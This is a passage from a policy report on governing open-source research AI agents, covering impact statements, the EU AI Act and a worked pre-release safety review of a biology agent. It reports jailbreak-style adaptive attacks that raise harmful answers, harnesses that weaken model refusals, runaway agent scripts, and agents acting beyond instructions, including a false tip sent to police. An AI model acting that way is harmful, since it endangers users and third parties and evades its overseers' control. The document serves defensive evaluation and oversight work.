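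In a 2021 *PNAS* article, Michael Bernstein and colleagues evaluated the review's first year, when it covered a large AI grant programme. All the researchers who responded were willing to submit future projects to the review, and 58% felt it had influenced the design of their project. The sample was small, and the 95% confidence interval for the 58% figure was 37% to 77%.

These are the researchers' own impressions, and people who depend on a grant programme may be polite about it. The 58% is therefore not directly comparable with the 17% in the ICLR study, which comes from changes visible in the papers. But early review has a real advantage, because a group that has not yet built its agent can still plan and budget for isolation, whereas an author with a finished paper may have to repeat the experiments. The figures cover only the first year, so a funder that wants to copy the design should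 ask Stanford how it runs the review today.

The panel's main weakness in reviewing agents is that it sees a plan rather than the code. The team may add a tool two years later, or publish the agent without the protections it promised. A funder could withhold the last payment until the team shows that the release matches its commitments. This would not affect companies or groups that fund their own work.

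### Are impact statements worth keeping?

Supporters argue that impact statements make researchers think about harms they would otherwise ignore, and that the statements create a public record. The evidence that they prompt reflection is mixed. Barnett and colleagues found that when the music-technology conference ISMIR offered an optional extra page for ethics in 2024, only 37 of 133 papers (28%) used it. At NIME, a conference on musical instruments and interfaces that requires a statement, 49 of 50 AI-related papers had one, but many were only a single paragraph on the subjects named in the instructions, such as funding and informed consent.

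A requirement therefore gets authors to write something, and the wording of the question largely determines what they write. This is a reason to improve the safeguards question at NeurIPS before concluding that statements are useless. In the audit, security papers that recognised the risk of misuse were more likely to offer at least general advice to defenders (52%, compared with 9% of the others). This may only mean that conscientious authors do both. For concrete countermeasures, the difference was too small to rule out chance.

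The stronger argument for impact statements is that they leave a record. The AI Scientist's developers described its runaway scripts in 2024, so anyone building a similar system could learn which limits to set. Happe and Cito could compare risks with countermeasures only because authors had written about both. A specific statement also lets a user check whether the release contains the container that the paper describes, which is impossible if the statement says only "not applicable".

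Impact statements take little effort and are worth keeping, but neither a conference nor a user should treat one as a safeguard. NeurIPS could adapt the USENIX rule to agents by asking which protections are on when someone installs the code, and which risks remain. The programme chairs could then make acceptance conditional on a release that matches the answer, as they did with other conditions for some papers in 2021. This would work best between provisional acceptance and the final version, when the authors still need the conference's approval. After a rejection they can publish the agent anyway, and most researchers in the ICLR study who resubmitted a flagged paper had left the methods and procedures in question unchanged.

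## The EU AI Act: what the law asks of open-source agents

Researchers can publish an agent even if a conference rejects their paper, but they must still follow the law. The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, covers anyone who supplies an AI system in the EU, wherever they are based. It can also apply to developers outside the EU when only their system's output is used there. The Act requires almost nothing of a group that publishes a research agent purely for science. Duties begin when someone sells the agent or adapts it for a regulated purpose such as medicine, and the strictest duties do not apply until December 2027 or August 2028.

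### What applies in December 2026

The Act entered into force in August 2024 but applies in stages. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. A system is high-risk if Annex III lists its intended use, which covers sensitive uses in areas such as recruitment, education and policing. It can also be high-risk as part of a regulated product, such as a medical device (Annex I).

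| Rules | Date they apply from |
|---|---|
| Bans on certain practices, such as social scoring | 2 February 2025 |
| Duties of companies that provide general-purpose models | 2 August 2025, or 2 August 2027 for models already on the market by then |
| Telling people that they are dealing with AI | 2 August 2026 |
| Marking AI-generated content | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market by then |
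| High-risk systems in the listed areas | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

The new dates are fixed, so Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) advises companies not to plan on another extension. The standards are still late. Only one, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's updated timeline, *AI Act* (2025).

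### The exemptions for research and open source

The broadest exemption is Article 2(6), reproduced in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, which covers AI systems and models specifically developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Biomni and The AI Scientist would probably qualify as long as scientists use them only for research. A copy of Biomni that helps doctors choose treatments would not. Magentic-UI is a harder case because its makers call it a research prototype, but people can use it to order pizza. The commercial model inside an agent is not made solely for science, so the model's provider still has duties under the Act.

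The exemption also covers a system's output. On a literal reading, the Act's rules on marking AI-generated text would therefore not apply to AI-written papers, and disclosure would depend on licences and publishers.

It is unclear how far the exemption covers commercial research. Stakeholders have asked the European Commission for clearer guidance, especially on pre-clinical research and product development, according to *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, a Commission statement republished by EOC.

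Article 2(8) separately exempts research, testing and development before a system goes on the market or into service. A laboratory can therefore study an unsafe prototype in a container without following the Act. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which might include running a general-purpose agent on live websites. Under the Act's preamble (AI Act Explorer), researchers must still follow ethical and professional standards and other EU law.

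Article 2(12) exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences, unless they are high-risk, fall under the bans or are subject to the transparency rules. Those exceptions cover nearly every duty the Act places on AI systems, so the exemption is narrower than its wording suggests. The main duty it removes is to support staff's knowledge of AI, a duty the 2026 amendments had already weakened.

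The Act's list of definitions does not include "free and open-source licence". A behavioural-use licence, like the one for the second version of The AI Scientist, may not qualify as one because it restricts what users can do. According to the preamble, developers lose the open-source exceptions if they make money from a component, including through paid support or a paid platform. Putting code in an open repository does not count as making money.

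### Model provider, agent builder and user

The Act divides duties among the company that provides the model, the provider of the AI system (here, usually whoever builds the agent) and the deployer (the person or organisation that uses the system professionally).

| Role | Main duties | Who enforces them |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Technical documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of the training content | The European Commission, through its AI Office |
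| Agent builder | Telling people that they are dealing with AI, and marking generated content; much more if the agent is high-risk | Usually a national authority |
| Deployer | Labelling deepfakes and some published text; if the agent is high-risk, also following its instructions, supervising it and keeping logs | Usually a national authority |

Providers of the most capable models must also manage large-scale "systemic" risks. Under a voluntary code of practice, they assign responsibility for overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring their management, and providing assurance (European Commission, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, 2026). These roles resemble the named owner in a good safety policy, but the builder of an ordinary agent has no duty to assign them. Enforcement has also begun to focus on the large model companies. The Commission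 has questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

The AI Office also supervises most agents whose maker provides the underlying model, such as OpenAI's Codex. The office can inspect premises, demand access to a system and impose fines. If unrelated companies make the agent and provide the model, a national authority normally supervises the agent.

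### A university publishes the code

A university group that releases a harness that calls a commercial model to analyse laboratory data probably has no duties under the Act, because the research exemption should cover the resulting agent. The group may also not have placed the agent on the market, since that requires supply "in the course of a commercial activity", whether paid or free.

The Act can also apply when someone puts a system into service, even if the activity isn't commercial. Putting a system into service means supplying it directly to a deployer for first use, or using it oneself, for its intended purpose. It is unclear whether uploading code to a public repository counts as direct supply. This matters most to a university whose agent is too general for the research exemption.

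The model's provider still has its own duties, which the European Commission enforces. A national authority could act against the university only if the exemptions did not apply. Even then, the Act would not require a container, a closed network or an approval gate unless the agent was high-risk. The Commission's *Living guidelines on the responsible use of generative AI in research* (2026) include non-binding recommendations for research organisations.

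### A company sells a hosted version

A company that publishes an agent's code and sells access to a hosted version is normally the provider of an AI system. It might claim the research exemption if it sells only to scientists. But Article 2(6) refers to systems "put into service" for research and does not mention placing them on the market, so it is unclear whether a commercial product qualifies.

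Without the exemption, the company must make sure users know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious, and must mark generated text in a machine-readable way. If the agent is meant to contact outsiders, such as to recruit people for a study, the company must make sure they know too. The same duties probably apply to the free version, because the company supplies it as part of its business and the open-source exemption does not cover the transparency rules.

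A university that buys access to an agent for its staff is probably the deployer, even though the company selling access runs the servers. Jones Walker's *Label Me This* (2026), which summarises the Commission's transparency guidelines, explains that a deployer is whoever takes responsibility for the decision to use a system and for how it is used, whether or not they have technical control over it.

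A national authority enforces the company's duties, unless the company or a sister company also makes the model. Companies that breach the transparency rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Transparency*. For small companies the limit is the lower of the two, so a start-up with a turnover of €2 million would risk a fine of at most €60,000.

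The company could also make its agent high-risk through its own marketing. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat a system as high-risk if its provider presents it as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently rule out high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service is not enough if the company's examples promote them. An approval gate does not prevent the classification either, because human involvement does not change a system's purpose, according to the summary of the draft in Mondaq's *EU AI Act*. The draft is not binding, and the final version may differ.

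### A hospital adapts the agent for patient care

If a hospital changes the agent to recommend treatments, the research exemption no longer applies, and the hospital becomes both the provider and the deployer of the new system. Software that guides treatment is usually a medical device, so the high-risk rules would normally apply from 2 August 2028. Prioritising emergency patients is on the list of sensitive uses, so the rules would apply to an agent that does this from 2 December 2027. Medical-device and data-protection laws already apply.

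The high-risk rules come closest to requiring enforced controls. The hospital would have to manage risks, arrange human oversight and protect the system against attacks. Gertler and colleagues point out that the Act also requires a high-risk system to keep automatic logs throughout its lifetime. The system's documentation must cover how its parts fit together, how the provider tested it and what later changes were planned. An agent that rewrites its own code, as HyperAgents does, could make changes that nobody planned, and the hospital might then need a new assessment. In June 2026 the Commission was still preparing guidelines on such changes and on the division of responsibilities, according to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026).

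The hospital also needs a written agreement with the model's provider on the information and technical access it requires. The university does not have to sign one, because the Act exempts those who publish open-source tools other than general-purpose models. If the university counts as the agent's original provider, it would normally have to give the hospital documentation, known failure modes and access for testing. It can avoid this duty by stating clearly, even in one sentence of a README, that its agent must not be turned into a high-risk system, though this does not stop the hospital from using the code.

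National authorities would enforce the hospital's duties, but two questions could delay or prevent this:

- **Devices made in-house:** EU law lets hospitals make some devices for their own use without an outside assessment. The product route to high-risk status depends on whether the device needs such an assessment, so it is unclear whether these devices are covered.
- **Early adoption:** High-risk systems already in service when the rules start to apply are exempt until their design changes significantly. It is not settled whether replacing the language model counts as such a change. Systems intended for public authorities, which may include some public hospitals, must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

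### The United States

American law is less likely than the EU AI Act to apply to a small group that publishes a research agent. California's SB 53 covers developers who train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, which a group that writes a harness around someone else's model does not do. Its strictest requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

Colorado's SB 26-189, enacted in 2026, could apply to smaller developers because it depends on what a system does. According to Gertler and colleagues, it requires documentation for technology that materially influences consequential decisions. It might cover an agent that screens job applicants, but would normally not cover one that analyses laboratory data.

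Özcan and colleagues describe the federal risk-management framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology as voluntary. General laws on computer crime, exports and deceptive business practices also apply to small groups, but they do not specifically require sandboxing or safety tests for research agents. Gertler and colleagues found no law, in the US or elsewhere, that sets common documentation requirements for all agents.

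### Should open research stay exempt?

Supporters of the exemptions can argue that the law should regulate the use of a harness, since it causes no harm until somebody runs it. The hospital knows its patients and can test the agent in its own setting, whereas the university cannot foresee every use of its code. A research group of three people could not afford a compliance department, and might stop publishing code that others need in order to find faults. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2021 estimate that open science adds €65–95 billion a year to the EU economy, though that figure covers far more than AI agents.

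The case against the exemptions is that an agent's purpose is a poor predictor of the damage it can do. A script that deletes a home directory or attacks another server is just as harmful when a scientist runs it for research. The division of duties also leaves a gap between the model and the harness. A harness can weaken a model's refusals, as DrugAgent's did. The model's provider has duties for the model but does not write the harness, and the people who write the harness may have no duty to test the two together.

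This gap does not justify applying the full high-risk rules to every university prototype. A narrower rule could require anyone who publishes an agent that runs code to turn on isolation by default and test it before release. Users could still turn isolation off, so the rule would mainly protect careless users. But it would place little burden on developers, and universities and funders could adopt it without waiting for the EU to amend the Act again.

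## How to review a research agent before release

The EU AI Act imposes almost no requirements on a university that publishes a research agent for science, so the group that built the agent and the institutions around it have to decide when it is ready. The review below follows a hypothetical release from impact statement to decision. Most of the tests take little effort and need no statistics, because they check controls that either hold or fail, such as a network block. Measuring how often the agent helps with dangerous requests is harder, and a small group can support only modest claims about it.

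### The agent and its impact statement

Four university researchers have built an open biology agent that reads papers, runs code and drafts laboratory protocols. It calls a commercial model over the internet, and one of its tools can order DNA and reagents from suppliers. The group wants to publish the code, prompts and tools, and users will supply their own key for the model.

The researchers write in a one-paragraph impact statement that the agent could speed up routine biology. They warn that someone might use it to plan dangerous experiments, that model-written code can be insecure, and that results may be wrong. They advise users to run it in a container and check its output. These warnings are accurate, but they do not protect someone who installs the agent.

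### Official guidance on agent security

The most practical official source for such a group is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The agencies recommend credentials that expire when the job ends, defaults that make an agent stop and ask a person when it is uncertain, and isolation that prevents the agent from writing to its logs. Access should start small and grow as evidence accumulates. The agencies also advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which would rule out some of the protocols a biologist might request.

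On 16 October 2026, the standards institute NIST and two other US agencies, both working in security, published ten voluntary practices for handling agents that take significant actions nobody told them to take. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* groups the practices into preparing, detecting, responding, recovering and reporting. The agencies wrote them mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, but much of the advice on testing and stopping an agent also suits a university.

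NIST followed on 27 October with ten principles for agent identity. As Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises them, every agent needs its own identity, access that is minimal, temporary and revocable, and a record of its actions that it cannot alter. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet every principle.

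NIST lists single agents and groups of agents among the proposed uses for a new series of security controls. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST also plans guidance on incidents involving autonomous agents. None of these documents specifically covers publishing an agent as open code, so the group releasing the agent has to adapt them.

### From warnings to a policy

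The group lists each risk in its own row, with a control and a responsible person. It adds a row for runaway jobs, which the impact statement did not mention. As before, the relay is a program outside the container that forwards permitted requests.

| Risk | Control | Enforcement point | Default | Owner | Test | Response to failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network access: the agent leaks data or fetches malicious code | The container can reach only the relay, which has a short list of addresses | Relay; also the firewall on a cluster | All other addresses blocked | Lead developer | Try a forbidden address through every tool | Stop runs and withdraw the version |
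| Credentials: a script steals the model key | The relay holds a key made for this project, which expires after 30 days | Relay and model provider | No key in the container | Lead developer | Search the container for a dummy key stored in the relay | Cancel the key and warn users |
| Hazardous requests: the agent helps with a dangerous protocol | A screening check in the agent, plus the provider's safeguards | Code, which users can edit, and model provider | Check on | Biosafety adviser | Compare the agent with the base model on 50 hazardous requests | Hold back or withdraw the protocol tool |
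| Spending: a loop or thief runs up a bill | A daily budget and a cap on the account | Relay and model provider | $20 a day | Project manager | Set the budget to $1 and run a harmless loop | Block requests and cancel the key |
| Laboratory orders: the agent buys something wrong or dangerous | The agent writes a shopping list, and a person places the order | Supplier's account, which the agent cannot use | Ordering tool left out | Laboratory manager | Ask for an order from an imitation supplier | Cancel orders and suspend the account |
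| False results: a scientist relies on an invented or distorted finding | Separate scoring, saved traces and a source for each claim | Scoring container that the agent cannot reach | On | Senior scientist | Give the agent ten tasks with planted errors | Correct the results and tell users |
| Runaway jobs: the agent continues after a fault | An outside stop command, a time limit and protected logs | Host computer or cluster scheduler | Two hours | Security contact | Stop a harmless endless job and check the logs | End all runs and fix before restarting |

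The credentials row addresses a known weakness of ordinary model keys. In NIST's *Back to the Future*, Fisher and Galluzzo explain that such a key does not prove who is using it, so anyone who obtains it can call the service. Developers often leave these keys unprotected in configuration files and logs.

The spending row needs two caps, one at the relay and one at the provider, because a thief with the key can bypass the relay and call the provider directly. Lebanon24's Arabic-language report *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟* describes a leak of model keys from the hosted service of OpenCode, a coding agent. Users reported unauthorised charges of up to $1,700 in one night. Only a cap at the provider would have limited those losses.

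Leaving out the ordering tool adds a few minutes to each order and removes one of the worst possible accidents. Keeping the tool and relying on DNA suppliers to screen orders might not have been enough. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, the new American screening policy applies only to federally funded science, and users of an open agent may have no federal funding.

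The group also keeps approval requests rare so that users continue to read them. Under the Australian guidance, designers or operators should decide which actions need approval, rather than leaving that decision to the agent. The group therefore writes a fixed list of these actions, including deleting a user's data and adding an address to the relay.

### Tests before release

The tests start with a clean installation. Someone who did not build the agent follows the README on a new machine and changes no settings. The developers are a poor choice because their own computers may contain keys, packages or network rules that a new user will not have. The tester records whether the container starts by itself, which addresses it can reach and whether each default matches the table.

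Next, the tester makes a harmless attempt at each forbidden action, using an address the group controls, a dummy key, a $1 budget, a fake supplier and a copy of the log. The tester must repeat each attempt through every route the agent has, including the terminal, the literature search and any plugin. After release, the group can keep the dummy key as a "canary", a decoy that alerts them if anyone uses it.

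The American agencies recommend testing controls with both people and AI systems before deployment. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, they advise using an AI attacker only where its escape could not harm critical systems. (SI, short for "super intelligence", is the term US federal agencies now use for AI.) A university group should therefore give such an attacker a disposable machine with no route to the campus network.

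The comparison with the base model takes longer. A biosafety specialist writes 50 hazardous requests, and the group sends each one to the agent and to the base model without the agent's harness. A second specialist judges the answers without knowing which system produced them. The group also submits 50 ordinary laboratory requests, since an agent that refuses everything would pass a test with only hazardous ones. The group should ask the model provider's permission first, because a batch of hazardous requests could get the group's account suspended. The group keeps the dangerous answers out of the public traces.

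Because both systems receive the same requests, the group can count the cases in which they differ. Suppose the base model refuses five requests that the agent answers harmfully, and the reverse never happens. If the harness made no difference, either system would be equally likely to be the harmful one in each case, and the probability that it would be the agent all five times would be (1/2)^5, or about 3%. A test with fifty requests can therefore detect a rise in harmful answers of about 10 percentage points, but a rise of two or four points (one or two requests) could easily be chance.

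The next test covers the logs and the stop command. The tester starts a harmless job that launches other jobs, then issues the stop command and checks that every process has ended and no more requests reach the relay. The log should contain all the tester's actions, including blocked ones. The tester then switches off logging, which should stop the run, since the ten practices call for a shutdown policy that also covers monitor outages.

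Isolating one computer may not stop an agent that has access to several connected services. Participants in a NIST workshop raised this concern, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. The test therefore includes cancelling the key and confirming that the provider rejects it.

The last test checks whether the agent reports false results. A scientist prepares ten tasks with known defects. These can follow Ding and colleagues' list of ways an agent's claim can fail, which includes a weak baseline, an invented citation and a result picked from many attempts. One task might have a missing data file, to see whether the agent reports the gap or makes up the numbers.

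### What 50 clean trials can support

If the agent fails none of the 50 hazardous requests, its true failure rate may still be above zero. The usual way to express this is an upper 95% bound. With a failure rate of p, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. The bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If an agent passes 50 trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 5.8%. An agent with a higher failure rate would pass all 50 less than 5% of the time. To lower the bound to 1%, the group needs 299 trials without a failure.

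| Trials | Failures | Upper 95% bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 25.9% |
| 50 | 0 | 5.8% |
| 50 | 1 | 9.1% |
| 50 | 2 | 12.1% |
| 299 | 0 | 1.0% |
| 473 | 1 | 1.0% |

The trials have to be independent. Sending one request three times does not count as three trials, because an agent that refuses it once is likely to refuse it again. Fifty near-copies of a question about one toxin have the same problem. The bound also applies only to requests like those in the test, so if the specialist wrote requests only about bacteria, it does not cover viruses.

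These calculations matter much less for a firewall rule or a spending cap. Such a control usually behaves the same way every time, so one attempt through a forgotten plugin may reveal much more than 299 repeated attempts through the terminal.

Tests of this size will also miss rare failures. Lebanon24 mentions a laboratory that disclosed six incidents in 141,006 evaluations. At that rate, 299 trials would have about a 1.3% chance of including one. The container, the budget and the stop command have to limit the damage from failures the tests miss.

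### Users who keep trying

The bound assumes that requests come from a fixed pool, regardless of how the agent answered earlier ones. A malicious user reads each refusal and rewrites the request, so the attempts depend on one another and move towards the kinds of request the agent handles worst. An average over typical requests is a poor guide to how the agent handles those. In the tests by Lee and colleagues, for example, the CACTUS harness raised GPT-5.5's rate of harmful answers by 4 percentage points on direct requests but by 58 points under an adaptive attack.

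Even if a safeguard rarely fails, a user can get past it by trying repeatedly. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, a user who made 100 attempts would have about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99^100) of succeeding at least once. A user who learns from the refusals would probably need fewer attempts.

The group should test for this separately and report the result differently. It could give two people and an attack program a fixed budget, such as one day and 500 attempts, and record how long they take to get the first harmful answer. If they get none, the group can report that this attack failed within that budget, but it should not convert the 500 attempts into a percentage.

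### Release, delay or hold back a part

The group writes its decision rules before testing. It will delay the release in any of these cases:

- A forbidden action succeeds with default settings.
- The stop command leaves a process running, or the log misses an action.
- The agent gives a harmful answer to any of the 50 requests.
- A row in the policy has no owner, or a required review is unfinished.

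Suppose the first round goes fairly well. The container starts by default and the stop command works. The network block works in the terminal, but the literature tool follows a link to the forbidden address. The base model gives no harmful answers, but the agent gives two, both while drafting protocols. The agent detects seven of the ten planted errors.

The group decides to delay the release. The developers can probably repair the literature tool in a day by sending its traffic through the relay. The two harmful answers are too few to show that the harness made the model worse, but they put the upper bound at 12.1%, and the group's rule applies regardless of the cause. The group could publish the reading and analysis tools after a successful retest and hold back the protocol tool. This staged release would give most users what they need.

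The three missed errors do not block the release, because a scientist is supposed to check the drafts anyway. But the group has to publish the figure so that users do not mistake the built-in check for a guarantee.

After changing the protocol tool, the group needs 50 new requests, because the developers have seen the old ones and may have fixed only those two cases. If the agent passes, the group should not just call it "safe", but can report that it gave no harmful answers to 50 direct requests, along with the upper bound of 5.8% on the rate of harmful answers and the result of the adaptive test.

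Under the ten practices, senior leadership decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. In a university group, that would normally be the principal investigator, who also gains from publishing early. It is therefore better to require a second signature from somebody outside the group.

### Retesting after a change

A seemingly minor change can alter an agent's behaviour considerably. Gertler and colleagues cite a coding benchmark on which the same model solved 2% of tasks in one harness and 12% in another. They also cite OpenAI's preliminary finding that its models' tendency to attack systems outside their task can be more than a hundred times lower with a production harness and system prompt than in a research set-up. That figure comes from one evaluation, but it is a good reason not to apply old safety results to a new prompt.

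| What changed | What the group repeats |
|---|---|
| The model, including a new version from the same provider | Hazardous and ordinary requests on both the agent and the new base model, planted errors, adaptive test, spending test |
| The instructions to the model | Hazardous and ordinary requests, planted errors, adaptive test |
| A tool, or a service that it calls | Forbidden actions through that tool, hazardous and ordinary requests, adaptive test |
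| The container, relay or software packages | Clean installation, forbidden actions, logs and stop command |
| Nothing in the code for six months | Clean installation and ten new hazardous requests |

The last row is there because a hosted service can change while the agent's code stays the same. Gertler and colleagues describe an attack in which a tool changes after someone has vetted it but is still trusted. The group can reduce this risk by fixing the exact version of every package and tool it controls. With each release, it should also publish a record of the model, prompts, tools, permissions and container used in the tests. Users who change any of these will then know that the test results may no longer apply.

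### Withdrawing a version

The group commits to withdrawing a version if the agent escapes its container, exposes a key or gives out a dangerous protocol under default settings. It marks the version as withdrawn, publishes a warning, removes the container image and tells anyone whose systems the agent affected. These steps don't stop existing copies from working, so the agent could check a public list of withdrawn versions when it starts and exit if its own version is listed. Anyone can delete this check, but most people who have just missed the warning won't.

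Some incidents are discovered or reported months later. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive at the security company Mitiga notes that a false tip from one of Anthropic's models to the Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days. OpenAI notified Australia of a breach after 84 days. A group that deletes its logs after 30 days would have no logs left to examine in such a case. Keeping them for six months would be safer, unless they contain private data that the group must delete sooner.

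The same article criticises the ten practices for excluding actions caused by prompt injection. The agencies treat these actions as instructed, because an attacker gave the instruction. This distinction may help laboratories study a model's own tendencies, but it matters little to someone whose files the agent has deleted. The group's policy should cover harmful actions whether or not prompt injection caused them, as well as near misses.

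Before publishing a repaired version, the group replays the recorded steps of the incident and confirms that the new control stops them. This is also a recovery step in the ten practices. Replaying the steps is more reliable than giving the agent the original request again, because the agent may act differently the second time.

### Dividing the work

The research group runs the tests, maintains the version record and answers reports. It should not expect the university to leave all responsibility with users, although some rules, such as Wharton's *Agentic AI Guidelines*, assume that users are accountable for what agents do on their behalf. Users can only accept that responsibility sensibly if the developers have told them what the agent can access. The group can also borrow a rule from Clemson University's *Acceptable Use of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), under which submitting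 a request for a tool that needs review does not by itself allow research-division staff to start using it.

University security staff repeat the clean installation and retest the forbidden actions, because the developers may overlook faults in their own work. The security staff also need the power to refuse connections. In *Responsible Use of AI Tools*, the University of Missouri System tells staff to avoid connecting AI tools to research platforms, email or finance systems without review and approval. This rule would apply to an ordering tool that somebody had quietly linked to a university purchasing account.

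The biosafety committee supplies the hazardous requests, judges the answers and decides whether the group may release the protocol tool. A federal policy of July 2026 already requires American universities to review related work. It bans funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which covers work that could make a biological agent more harmful in specified ways. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* explains that institutions must check all their federally funded life-sciences research against the policy, set up a review structure and name a responsible official.

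This policy probably does not cover the AI agent itself. Wain-Hobson, in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, notes that the policy excludes purely computational work unless a country or institution "of concern" is involved. It applies once computational work results in a covered biological agent. A committee that waits until then would see the experiment but not the software that proposed it, so the university should add AI agents that draft protocols to the committee's remit. The policy's wording may also cause disputes. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some supporters of tighter regulation find it vague.

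Funders can pay for the review and make it a condition of the grant. The July policy shows how much leverage they have, since an institution that breaches it can lose its funding and become ineligible for up to five years. Such penalties would be excessive for a missing test in a research prototype, and might encourage groups to hide problems. A funder could start by refusing to accept the software as finished until the group submits the completed table and the test results.

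The code host can prevent some simple mistakes and spread warnings, but it cannot judge whether a biology protocol is dangerous. GitHub, for example, can block an upload that contains a recognisable access key, and it lets developers publish security advisories. The research group has to turn on the relevant features and write the advisory. Users can then follow the Australian guidance and run only versions on an approved list.

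The cluster operator sets the permitted addresses, the time limit and the maximum computing power, and stores the logs outside the user's account. The ten practices include a strict list of addresses and a monitored gateway, and Purdue's computing centre already requires an explicit time limit for substantial jobs. These controls cover agents on the cluster but not a copy that someone runs at home.

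### Costs and a lighter review

For a small group, most of the cost of a review is people's time. If 50 hazardous requests are sent to two systems, a specialist who spends five minutes on each of the 100 answers needs a little over eight hours to judge them. With 299 requests, judging the 598 answers would take about 50 hours, not counting the time to write the requests. Few university groups could do that for every release, and the result would still not cover adaptive misuse. For most of them, 50 requests and strong limits outside the agent are a better use of the money.

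Universities can spread the work of review by maintaining a shared relay, a standard container and a set of test scripts. One assessment can also cover several similar versions of an agent. National Law Review notes that the ten practices allow a single risk assessment for multiple runs.

Many agents do not need the full review. The University of Helsinki (2026) offers a useful model. In May it banned OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, and similar platforms from its centrally managed devices, but it may grant exceptions for AI research. Agents allowed under an exception must run in an isolated environment, use dedicated accounts with limited rights, and process only open or synthetic data. The University of Vermont's *Agentic AI Guidance* adds quick questions for users, such as what data the agent can reach and whether it needs that access.

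A group could use a lighter review if its agent meets all of these conditions by default:

- It runs in isolation and can reach only a short list of addresses.
- It uses open or synthetic data.
- It cannot order materials, operate equipment or contact other people.
- Its only credential is a model key with a spending cap.
- Its makers did not design it for hazardous biology, chemistry or offensive security.

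The lighter review consists of a one-page policy, the clean installation, tests of the forbidden actions, and checks of the logs and stop command. A developer with prepared scripts could probably finish it in a day. Security staff should confirm the answers, because developers have a reason to classify their own agent as low-risk.

A general agent that runs code can receive a dangerous question even if its makers built it to analyse weather data. The lighter review therefore includes ten direct hazardous requests from a set that the university keeps private. If the agent helps with none of them, the upper bound on its failure rate is still 26%, so a clean result proves very little about small risks. The test would almost certainly expose an agent that helped with 72% of such requests, as GPT-5.2 did inside DrugAgent. It would miss an agent with a 24% failure rate, like Biomni's with the same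 model, only about 6% of the time.

If the group later adds a tool that breaks one of the conditions, such as a tool that sends email or controls a pipetting robot, the next version needs the full review.
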